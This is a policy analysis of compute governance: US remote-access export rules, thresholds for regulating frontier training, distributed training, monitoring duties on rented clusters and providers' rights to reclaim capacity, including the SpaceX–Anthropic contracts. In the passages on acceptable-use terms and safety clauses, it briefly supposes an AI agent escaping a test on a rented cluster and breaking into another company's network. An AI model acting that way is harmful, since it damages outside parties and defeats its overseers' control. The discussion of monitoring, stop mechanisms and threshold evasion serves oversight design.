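US export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technology that move from one country or person to another. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to those controls, because the provider didn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

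BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to people who use American technology remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, telling Congress that the existing physical controls did not apply to remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule, because the agency's request for this power suggests that existing law does not already provide it.

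BIS can reasonably defend requiring a licence for new sales of chips that will serve a restricted company. Export controls have long depended partly on what the buyer will do with a product, so the requirement extends an existing approach, and the chips do cross a border. The 2009 advice concerned the provider's service to its customer, not the earlier sale of the chips to the provider.

BIS's authority over chips already in a data centre is more doubtful. It relies on the idea that a new use can count as a transfer within a country, even if the chip doesn't move. But if the only change is that a different customer logs in, the licence requirement in practice covers the service, which BIS had said was outside its controls.

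BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a restricted company receives the chips. It advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on the older advice now has to decide whether to report rentals it had thought were legal.

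BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The main argument for the rule is that banning chip sales to Chinese companies achieves much less if they can still rent the same chips. BIS argues that access to large amounts of computing power could help restricted countries develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

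Chinese companies have clearly used this option. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides them with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Associated Press (2026). It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before BIS issued the rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

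The total amount Chinese renters use is harder to establish. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew as importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. But Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that mostly Western companies run the country's largest cloud data centres and use them mainly for their own needs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Import figures alone can't show how much of the growth came from Chinese renters.

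Lawyers who advise the industry object mainly to the uncertainty and the burden on providers. WilmerHale consider the threshold notably low. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies submit comments on the threshold and how it combines sites. Sellers now have to examine their customers' customers, so a data centre may have to reveal confidential business relationships to get its next shipment of chips.

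A higher threshold would reduce that burden without giving up much control over frontier training. At 40% utilisation, even 10,000 H100s would take almost 300 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models and their use in military and intelligence work, both of which can take fewer chips than training. The right threshold depends on which of these uses the government wants to prevent.

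Malaysia has promised to comply but is seeking clarification. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would tell all 117 approved data centre projects to follow the requirements once Washington officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The 90-day period has already begun, so long talks between the two governments would leave operators with little time to apply.

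The economic cost to Malaysia looks manageable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the restrictions could lower growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That case assumes that data centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule screens customers by nationality and ownership but doesn't assess whether a training run is safe. Under the remote-access control, an American, British or Indian developer can rent any number of chips overseas without a licence, provided it isn't working for a restricted company. The developer doesn't have to test its model, monitor its agents or show that it can stop the job. But a Chinese university spin-off that wants 1,000 H100s for harmless medical research needs a licensed provider.

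BIS could ask about a run's purpose when it reviews a licence application, and might attach safety conditions to the licence. The rule requires neither, and BIS would never receive an application for most frontier runs. Biden's order, by contrast, would have given the government information about safety tests for any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including runs by American developers.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States either. National Law Review explains that a chip installed in an American data centre has not left the country, so BIS has no export to control. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required American cloud companies to identify such a customer.

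### Provider duties in Malaysia, the EU and China

Malaysia is planning rules that would require operators to report their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. The rules would apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry is also collecting information about operators' customers, but it had no details of those based in China when Johari replied to questions in November.

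Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had not previously had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. They would have to ask their tenants, who might have to ask a cloud company. The government expects to introduce a separate data centre bill in 2027.

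The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the developer, so a cloud company that only rents out chips doesn't have to report a customer whose training run passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, but these duties concern the security of their services, not the purpose of a customer's training run.

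China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer it to the public. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify users' real identities for services such as internet access. That helps the authorities trace users, but the duty doesn't depend on how much compute a user has or whether they are training a model.

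## What shared and movable capacity does to compute rules

Early proposals for governing AI through compute assumed that one developer would train a frontier model on one large cluster in one long run. Lawmakers wrote rules for a period when, as Ansari describes, a few laboratories each ran a few very long computations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then find out who was scaling up pretraining by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it.

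If a developer uses several clusters for a training run, the size of one cluster doesn't indicate the size of the run. If several customers share a cluster, its size doesn't indicate what any of them can train. And if a developer makes a model in stages, no single job includes all the compute used to make it.

These inferences can fail even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule, because chips are scarce enough that many developers take what they can get from several suppliers.

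### One model from three sites

Suppose an American developer makes a model in three stages of 40 days each. It pretrains the model at its own site, rents a cluster from Provider A to generate private training text, and rents another from Provider B for reinforcement learning. All the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation.

| | Developer's own site | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
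| Work | Pretraining | Data generation | Reinforcement learning |
| Chips | 40,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Chip-hours | 38.4 million | 14.4 million | 28.8 million |
| Compute used (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| How the work looks from outside | Training | Inference | Mostly inference, with some training |

The total is about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Only the developer can easily work this out, because its scheduler logs connect all three jobs to the same model.

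Provider A has an invoice for 14.4 million chip-hours and perhaps some telemetry. Both are consistent with serving customers, and Provider A can't tell whether the text its chips generate goes to paying users or into a training set. Provider B could reasonably conclude that it is hosting some training, but it has no record of the compute used on the model before the model arrived. There is no rental invoice for the developer's own site, and the electricity company there knows only the load.

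Neither provider hosts enough compute to pass California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Each stage would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> on its own, but the EU requires the developer to notify the Commission, so the providers don't have to report anything.

An alarm set at 14 million chip-hours, half the minimum needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would do better because it would flag both rentals. However, it would not show that they contributed to one model.

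### Choosing what to regulate

A law can base its duties on the site, the customer's total capacity, the training run or the developer as a whole. The table applies one existing, former or proposed trigger of each kind to the example.

| Unit | Trigger | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (Biden's revoked order) | No, the largest site reaches 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
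| Customer's total capacity | 12 million TPP (current US rule, for restricted customers overseas) | Only if the customer is restricted and the sites are overseas |
| Training run | 10<sup>26</sup> operations (California) | Yes, if generating the training text counts |
| Developer | $1 billion a year on AI research and development (a proposal) | Probably, but not certainly |

A site is the easiest unit to find and inspect. Satellites can photograph it, and an inspector can count its chips without relying on the developer. But the cluster threshold in Biden's order was too high for this case. Even together, the three sites reach only 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, and Ansari notes that the order also required networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The developer could therefore pass the order's training threshold without using any cluster large enough to meet the cluster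 threshold.

Lowering the site threshold to 10<sup>19</sup> would cover all three, along with any other site with at least about 10,000 H100s. The register would still be manageable, since Epoch AI's estimate that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 implies at most about 1,600 such sites. It would list the owners and the number of chips, but the tenants and their work could change the next day.

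Moving between sites doesn't change a customer's total capacity, and providers can count the chips in an order before any job starts. The US rule on remote access also covers customers who rent through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the developer in the example were a Chinese company and both providers were overseas, Provider A would exceed the threshold about 20 times over and Provider B about 40 times. Each provider would know it needed a licence without knowing anything about the other.

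The low threshold makes this possible, but it also covers many customers who couldn't train a frontier model. If the government raised it to 60,000 H100s to focus on frontier training, neither provider would see a customer above the limit, even though the developer has 85,000 chips in total. A capacity rule therefore has to either cover many harmless customers or include a way to add up the chips a customer gets from different providers.

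Measuring the training run comes closer to what lawmakers care about, because the compute counts towards a particular model wherever the chips are. It also leaves out weather forecasts and most chatbots. But it is hard to decide where a run begins and ends. California's law doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate text at Provider A counts. Without it, the example totals 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just below California's threshold.

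*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several other doubtful cases. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, all the compute used to run it could arguably count as training. Developers might also use a powerful model to discover a better design, then train a second model with too little compute to pass the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold would have reason to choose the most favourable answer.

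Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that continual learning could make it outdated to think of "the model" as a single object. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators would need a compute estimate for each model, and an auditor might have to examine several sites to check one estimate.

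Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by regulating the developer as a whole. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator wouldn't need to trace text from Provider A into a model at Provider B. The company's duties could also cover risks that can't be measured in FLOP, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

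They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise the bank itself, because its failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A frontier developer is more like a bank because it constantly changes its models and how it uses them.

Spending is an imperfect trigger, though. The example's 81.6 million chip-hours would cost about $900 million even at the $11 per chip-hour that Google reportedly pays for newer chips, so a company with few other expenses could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and still spend less than $1 billion. The established developers spend far more than that.

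Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that smaller companies might one day build very dangerous models, and that they don't have a very good answer for regulating them. They are less worried that a developer would split itself into several companies to stay below the limit, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious. This argument is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a new company that regulators have never heard of.

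California and New York already combine two of these units, since their heaviest duties depend on both a developer's revenue and training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible step towards their proposal.

### Adding up use across providers

The easiest way to find the total training compute is to ask the developer, as the EU does. The developer discloses one number and how it was calculated, and compute providers don't have to disclose anything about their customers.

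The regulator can check that number only roughly. At full speed, the chips in the example could have done 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the developer left out the reinforcement learning, it would report 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 26% across all three sites. An auditor might find that low, but a company could plausibly have left some chips idle or used them for experiments.

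A second option is for providers to share records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim compare splitting compute purchases among providers to "structuring" in banking, which means dividing a large transaction into amounts too small to report. They suggest an information-sharing system that would let providers recognise when one customer is buying compute from several of them. The system would need to identify who ultimately owns each customer, since the accounts might be in the names of different subsidiaries.

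Provider records alone would still leave a large gap because, as Ansari points out, they don't cover a developer's own machines. The pooled invoices of Providers A and B would account for 43.2 million chip-hours but miss the 38.4 million at the developer's own site, or 47% of the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats companies that supply their own compute as providers, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

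In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to customers as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They include these audits among measures that could start within about a year. Because BIS has too little money and outdated technology, Avellar and Grunewald would like accredited private auditors to do some of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

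Sharing chip-hour figures could also harm competition. The figures reveal a developer's spending and can reveal when it starts a large project. If providers exchanged them directly, Google and SpaceX would each learn how much compute Anthropic rents from the other, and both companies train models that compete with Anthropic's. Providers might also use the figures to coordinate prices.

Heim and his co-authors expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because they would apply only to a few large providers and to customers running workloads that cost at least tens of millions of dollars. That narrow scope wouldn't help a frontier developer that rents from a rival.

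Providers could more safely send their totals to a government agency or an independent body, which would add them up without telling the providers anything about one another. The recipient would still hold very sensitive information. Sastry and colleagues warn that even an employee moving from a regulator to a competing firm could carry knowledge with serious commercial and security consequences. The recipient would also have to convert hours on different chips to a common unit.

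A third remedy is to count linked sites together, as BIS does in its November rule. This is fairly easy when one operator runs all the sites, because it already has their records. The three sites in the example have different operators and mostly exchange finished text and model weights, so they probably wouldn't count as linked.

Counting linked sites together can also give an operator a reason not to link them, even if doing so would save money. Two sites that share work to make better use of their electricity may together exceed a threshold that neither would exceed on its own.

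Adding up compute matters less when duties attach to the company. A self-regulatory organisation is one body that could enforce such duties, and Lawfare reports that one is under active consideration inside the US executive branch. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics of this model fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that the organisation's rules would stifle the industry. If it also collected members' compute totals, it would have to keep each member's total confidential from the others, many of which would be competitors or suppliers.

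### How far distributed training weakens oversight

The three-site example doesn't rely on the newer methods for training over slow connections, which would let a developer divide the pretraining too. Kryś and colleagues conclude that these methods would make large runs harder to detect and easier to divide into workloads that each fall below a reporting threshold. They think recognising such a run would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information, and they complained in 2025 that customer checks and workload monitoring were developing too slowly. The November 2026 rule has since strengthened customer checks overseas, but only to identify companies from restricted countries.

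Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant, because low-communication training changes how a developer can arrange its chips but doesn't reduce the number it needs. The large cloud companies can also adopt any improvement themselves, and the fast memory in advanced chips remains expensive for everyone else.

Bandwidth and model quality also limit how far a developer can spread out pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that, with earlier methods, training eight separate copies reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. A developer would need about 50% more chip time to make up for that. Google's newer method appears to lose much less, at least on small models. Spreading out a run may therefore make each site smaller and harder to notice, but the developer would have to buy or rent more chips.

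In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that distributed training leaves an enforcement gap that is costly to exploit today, and that combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes and inspections could restore oversight.

Enforcement depends partly on who coordinates the training run. When a known company trains across its own and rented sites, a regulator can still question that company, demand its logs and fine it. The main risk is that its compute goes uncounted. When volunteers pool their machines, there may be no company to question, and a rule that depends on one would fail. Volunteer projects have so far been tiny compared with frontier runs, but Kryś and colleagues call for continued study of whether they can catch up. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if these projects stay far behind.

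### Chips that switch between training and inference

A cluster can switch from serving customers to training within hours without being moved, as some of the Amazon chips that Anthropic rents did in 2025.

Suppose a company registers a cluster of 100,000 H100s as a site for serving customers. Every night, when demand is low, it trains a model on the cluster for ten hours at 40% utilisation. This training uses about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a night, so the model passes the EU's threshold after about a week and California's after about 70 nights. The registration is accurate for the other 14 hours of the day, so an inspector who came in the afternoon would find only inference.

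Conversely, a site built for training may spend months serving customers because the developer has paused a run or sold more subscriptions than it expected. A register of chips therefore gives an upper limit on how much training a site could do, but is a poor measure of how much training the site is actually doing.

A regulator could require a new notice whenever the use changes. The November export rule is a partial precedent, since chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes, as National Law Review explains. But that rule is aimed at changes of customer, which are fairly rare, whereas a cluster that switched to training every evening and back every morning would generate 730 notices a year. It would be more sensible for the developer to log every switch and for an auditor to examine a sample.

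Serving customers can also create risks that a rule about training would miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the number of commercial users as a possible basis for a threshold. Such a threshold would cover a widely used model wherever it was trained, but not a powerful model that the developer used only internally.

### Duties to monitor jobs on rented machines

A law could instead require developers to monitor certain kinds of job, wherever those jobs run, whether at the developer's own site or a rented one. For example, it could require monitoring and a tested way to stop the job whenever a frontier model uses tools or can reach the internet. This requirement wouldn't depend on an estimate of total FLOP.

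It would also change which work gets the most attention. Pretraining uses the most compute in the three-site example, but a model in pretraining has no tools and can do little harm. The job at Provider B uses less compute but may involve thousands of agents writing and running code. A monitoring duty would apply mainly to that job, while a rule based on training compute would give more weight to pretraining.

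Usually only the developer can do this monitoring, and a stop command in its own software, like OpenAI's Control Room, also works on rented machines. Provider B generally can't see inside the job, but it could limit the cluster's internet connections, keep its own records of power and network use, and cut off the machines if the developer failed to act.

The rental contract has to give the developer permission to run its monitoring software, a reliable connection to its central control system, and enough extra chips. If four fifths of the compute at Provider B is used to generate attempts, monitoring would add about 16% to the total at OpenAI's estimated rate, so the developer would have to rent 34,800 chips instead of 30,000 or accept a slower run.

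A small developer might not be able to build such a system. It could use a managed service and pay the provider to monitor its jobs, but the provider would then see much more of its work. That would be a serious disadvantage if the provider also trained competing models. An independent monitoring company would reduce the conflict of interest, though it would need the same access to the developer's model and data.

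Monitoring also becomes more intrusive when it extends from research to customers. Ansari observes that checking individual requests to a model affects users' privacy far more directly than checking a training run. The records from the job at Provider B would mostly cover the actions of the developer's own agents, while a public chatbot's records would contain people's medical questions and business plans. A law could limit the duty to research jobs, but the developer would then have to keep the two sets of records apart on clusters that do both kinds of work.

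The technology for monitoring deployed models is more developed than the rules. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the inference stage and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial use. But that assessment assumes a cooperative company, and Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a company with the resources of a state. A developer that wants to comply can probably do so on rented machines. A regulator would need access to the developer's monitoring records, as well as the provider's invoices, to check that the developer has complied.

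## How suppliers can take capacity back

A compute provider can take capacity back by reclaiming individual machines, suspending a customer's service or ending the contract. The customer may have from 30 seconds to several months to react, depending on the provider's reason and the kind of capacity the customer rents.

### Grounds and notice periods

The standard terms of the large cloud companies allow them to suspend a customer's access or terminate its contract. Under suspension, the contract continues and the customer can get its machines back if it fixes the problem.

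| Ground | Typical notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider wants spot machines back | 30 seconds to two minutes | About 30 seconds at Google and Microsoft, two minutes at Amazon |
| Threat to security or to other customers | None | Amazon and Google can suspend service at once |
| Breach of acceptable-use terms | None to about a day | Google normally allows 24 hours to correct the breach |
| Non-payment | Little or none once a bill is overdue | Amazon can suspend service as soon as it notifies the customer |
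| Legal compulsion | Whatever the law allows | 90 days for existing services under the November export rule |
| Serious breach that the customer doesn't fix | About 30 days | Amazon's standard terms |
| Termination without a reason | 30 to 90 days | 30 days in Amazon's and Google's standard terms, 90 in SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic |

Spot customers often get too little warning to save a checkpoint of a large training run. If saving takes a minute, a customer with 30 seconds' notice has to resume from the previous checkpoint.

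Acceptable-use terms typically ban illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems, and a developer could violate these terms without meaning to. If an AI agent escaped from a test on a rented cluster and broke into another company's network, the provider would have grounds to suspend the developer within a day.

Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which mostly stay secret. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is partly public because CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, filed it with US regulators after removing confidential passages. It covers "bare metal" machines, which a provider hands over without its usual layer of software. A provider would generally find it easier to cut off a whole cluster of these machines than to stop one job. Planned repairs can also interrupt service, and CoreWeave attached its maintenance and notification policy to a similar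 agreement with Meta.

### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic

SpaceX's right to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic is unusually well documented because both companies have had to describe the contracts to investors.

| Date (2026) | Where the terms appeared | Payment | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
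| Late May | Musk's posts on X | Not mentioned | 90 days' notice after a "180 day lease" |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | 90 days' notice after lock-in periods ending in January and March 2027 |

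The May terms would have brought SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But Musk soon wrote, in posts quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*, that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He said SpaceX itself had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

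The terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allow 90 days' notice after three months, so the lease lasts at least about 180 days. Musk described a "180 day lease" followed by 90 days' notice, which would last at least 270 days if taken literally. The filing is the better guide because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors in it. SpaceX also told investors in the filing that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needed to.

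Under those terms, either side could have given notice from about August. The companies instead amended their agreements several times up to October, adding capacity and new lock-in periods. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum that assumes neither side leaves early, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Infobae calculates that if one side gave notice on the day each lock-in period ended, the contracts would end in late April and late June 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month from December through June, the total would be about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum.

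Nobody has reported a cancellation notice for Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. On 11 November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It claimed that the contract would not extend past mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen.

### Contracts that are harder to end

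Anthropic can leave its take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. According to CNA, neither side can end the Broadcom chip leases unless the other defaults.

"Non-cancellable" mainly describes Anthropic's duty to pay. A cloud company may still be able to suspend service over a security threat or a legal order, and large cloud contracts normally preserve that right. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers' compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", and did not limit the warning to SpaceX.

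Still, a cloud company with a contract until 2033 can't simply take the chips back next spring to use for its own models, as SpaceX can. In return, Anthropic can stop paying SpaceX with 90 days' notice if demand for Claude falls, whereas it would owe the three cloud companies for years.

### Musk's remark about harm to humanity

After SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal on 6 May, Musk posted that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. The post continued, "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

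Some coverage treated this as a term of the contract. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, discussed it under the heading "The kill-switch clause", but noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Euronews (2026) also found no confirmation.

SpaceX didn't mention such a right when it described the agreements in its filings of 20 May and 1 June. It listed only one way to end them, which was 90 days' notice. News reports on Anthropic's October prospectus don't mention a harm clause either. The contracts could still contain one, since a summary for investors needn't include every ground for termination, but Musk's post is the only public evidence that they do.

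After March 2027, SpaceX could give notice for any reason, including concern about what Claude was doing, so it would hardly need a harm clause. The clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act during a lock-in period or in less than 90 days.

On 10 July, when someone on X suggested that Musk could kill Anthropic by withdrawing its compute, he replied that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. Anthropic probably couldn't enforce that promise in court. Musk had called the company "evil" three months before renting it a supercomputer, so his opinion of it can change quickly. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and that most of the risk came from Musk himself.

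### What a fair safety clause would need

Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. A provider that competes with its customer might still have good reason to withdraw compute from a dangerous job. The question is how to write a clause that allows this without giving the provider a pretext to hurt a rival.

"Harm humanity" is too vague a standard. Anthropic's prospectus cites the company's recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI autonomy leading to unintended results. Musk could argue that a model that breaks into a company's computers has harmed people, and Anthropic could reply that the damage was too small to count as harm to humanity. A usable clause would name specific events, such as an agent on the rented machines entering an outside system without permission, or the developer failing to stop a job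 within an hour of a serious alert. It would also need to specify whether SpaceX could act on something a Claude model did on Amazon's chips.

Someone then has to establish what happened. SpaceX may have records of power use and network traffic, but it generally can't see the agents' reasoning or instructions. Its own model, Grok, also competes with Claude. An independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's records would be more credible. METR already has staff with such access, although they would be new to judging contract disputes.

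The notice period should depend on the danger. If an agent is attacking another company, even a day is too long, let alone 90. SpaceX could first ask Anthropic to stop the job, then cut the cluster's internet connection if it got no answer within minutes, and switch off the machines only if that didn't stop the attack. For a less urgent complaint, such as inadequate monitoring, Anthropic could have several weeks to respond.

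Anthropic would also need a quick way to appeal. Emergency procedures in commercial arbitration can produce a provisional ruling in about two weeks. But winning an appeal would help little if SpaceX had meanwhile given the chips to the Grok team. The contract could require SpaceX to leave the chips idle until the ruling, which would remove most of its incentive to invent a complaint. Two weeks' rent on the full capacity is about $1.4 billion, so the companies would have to agree in advance who bears that cost.

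SpaceX might also be too reluctant to use a safety clause. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the source of about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. A provider that depends this much on one customer has a strong reason to overlook a real danger. Letting an independent evaluator start the process would help with both this problem and the rivalry.

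### The exit right and the price

A supplier can use the threat of withdrawal to raise its prices. In November 2026 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that SpaceX could give Anthropic notice when data centre capacity was scarce, then offer it the same chips at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected capacity to become scarce because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax incentives for data centres and slow construction.

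Musk replied that the right "works both ways", according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. "If compute becomes plentiful and cheap, SpaceX revenue will drop," he wrote. Anthropic could then threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut the price. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that Musk had said in June that the deal might end, or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price.

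Both sides have the same legal right, but its value depends on the market at the time. At the end of 2026 the market favours SpaceX. Prices have been rising, and 90 days is not long enough to build a replacement. Musk claims that SpaceX can bring a data centre online in eight or nine months, compared with two and a half years for competitors. Anthropic would therefore have to find existing chips that nobody else has reserved.

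The May contract gives some idea of how much higher the price could go. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $11 per chip-hour, about twice as much, though the comparison isn't exact because some of Anthropic's chips are an older generation.

SpaceX's power to double Anthropic's price comes mostly from the shortage of chips, rather than from the cost of moving. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service. That estimate appears to date from when the contract cost $1.25 billion a month. Doubling the price would have added another $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic would have recovered the cost of moving in about two and a half to four months if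 similar chips had been available elsewhere at the old price.

Anthropic's ability to pay sets another limit. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and grew by 47% in the third, to about $5.7 billion a month. Doubling the full $3.1 billion monthly payment would bring it to $6.2 billion, more than Anthropic's monthly revenue. But the first contract can't end before late April 2027, when revenue would be about $18 billion a month if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. At that level, Anthropic could pay double or even triple if it had to.

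SpaceX would also take a risk by giving notice. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for a very large number of chips or use them to train Grok. Its other large customers could become wary, since its contracts with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI have similar exit terms. SpaceX might also benefit less from a construction slowdown than Palihapitiya expects. Deutsche Bank analysts warned that its own planned capacity in Texas could face delays.

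### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Cloud companies rarely publicise when they cut off a customer for misuse. One well-documented exception involved data storage and AI services rather than training. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

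Microsoft did not detect this use itself. It acted only after journalists made a specific allegation based on leaked documents and interviews. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said investigators had not looked at the customer's data. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands.

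A provider's ordinary records can therefore help confirm an allegation even if they wouldn't have prompted one. With training, too, an invoice for 30,000 chips probably wouldn't alert a provider to a dangerous run, but it could support a whistleblower's account of one.

The customer also had plenty of time to move, because seven weeks passed between the first report and the announcement. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon. A single 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry that much in less than two days. Microsoft enforced its terms but probably didn't end the surveillance.

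A developer could copy a model's weights even more easily, since they take up far less space. But it couldn't continue a frontier training run without tens of thousands of suitable chips, so losing a provider would delay the developer much longer than it seems to have delayed Unit 8200.

### An orderly exit

With 90 days' notice, a developer can leave a rented site without losing any work. It would need to:

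1. Look for replacement chips immediately, because this takes the longest.
2. Drain the site by having the scheduler send no new long jobs there. Short jobs can finish, and long ones can run until the developer is ready to move them.
3. Copy checkpoints, finished weights and any data it wants to keep, then test that a job restarts correctly from the copies.
4. Move customers' requests to other sites in stages, checking that the service stays fast enough.
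5. Delete the weights and data from the old site and cancel every password and key that worked there.

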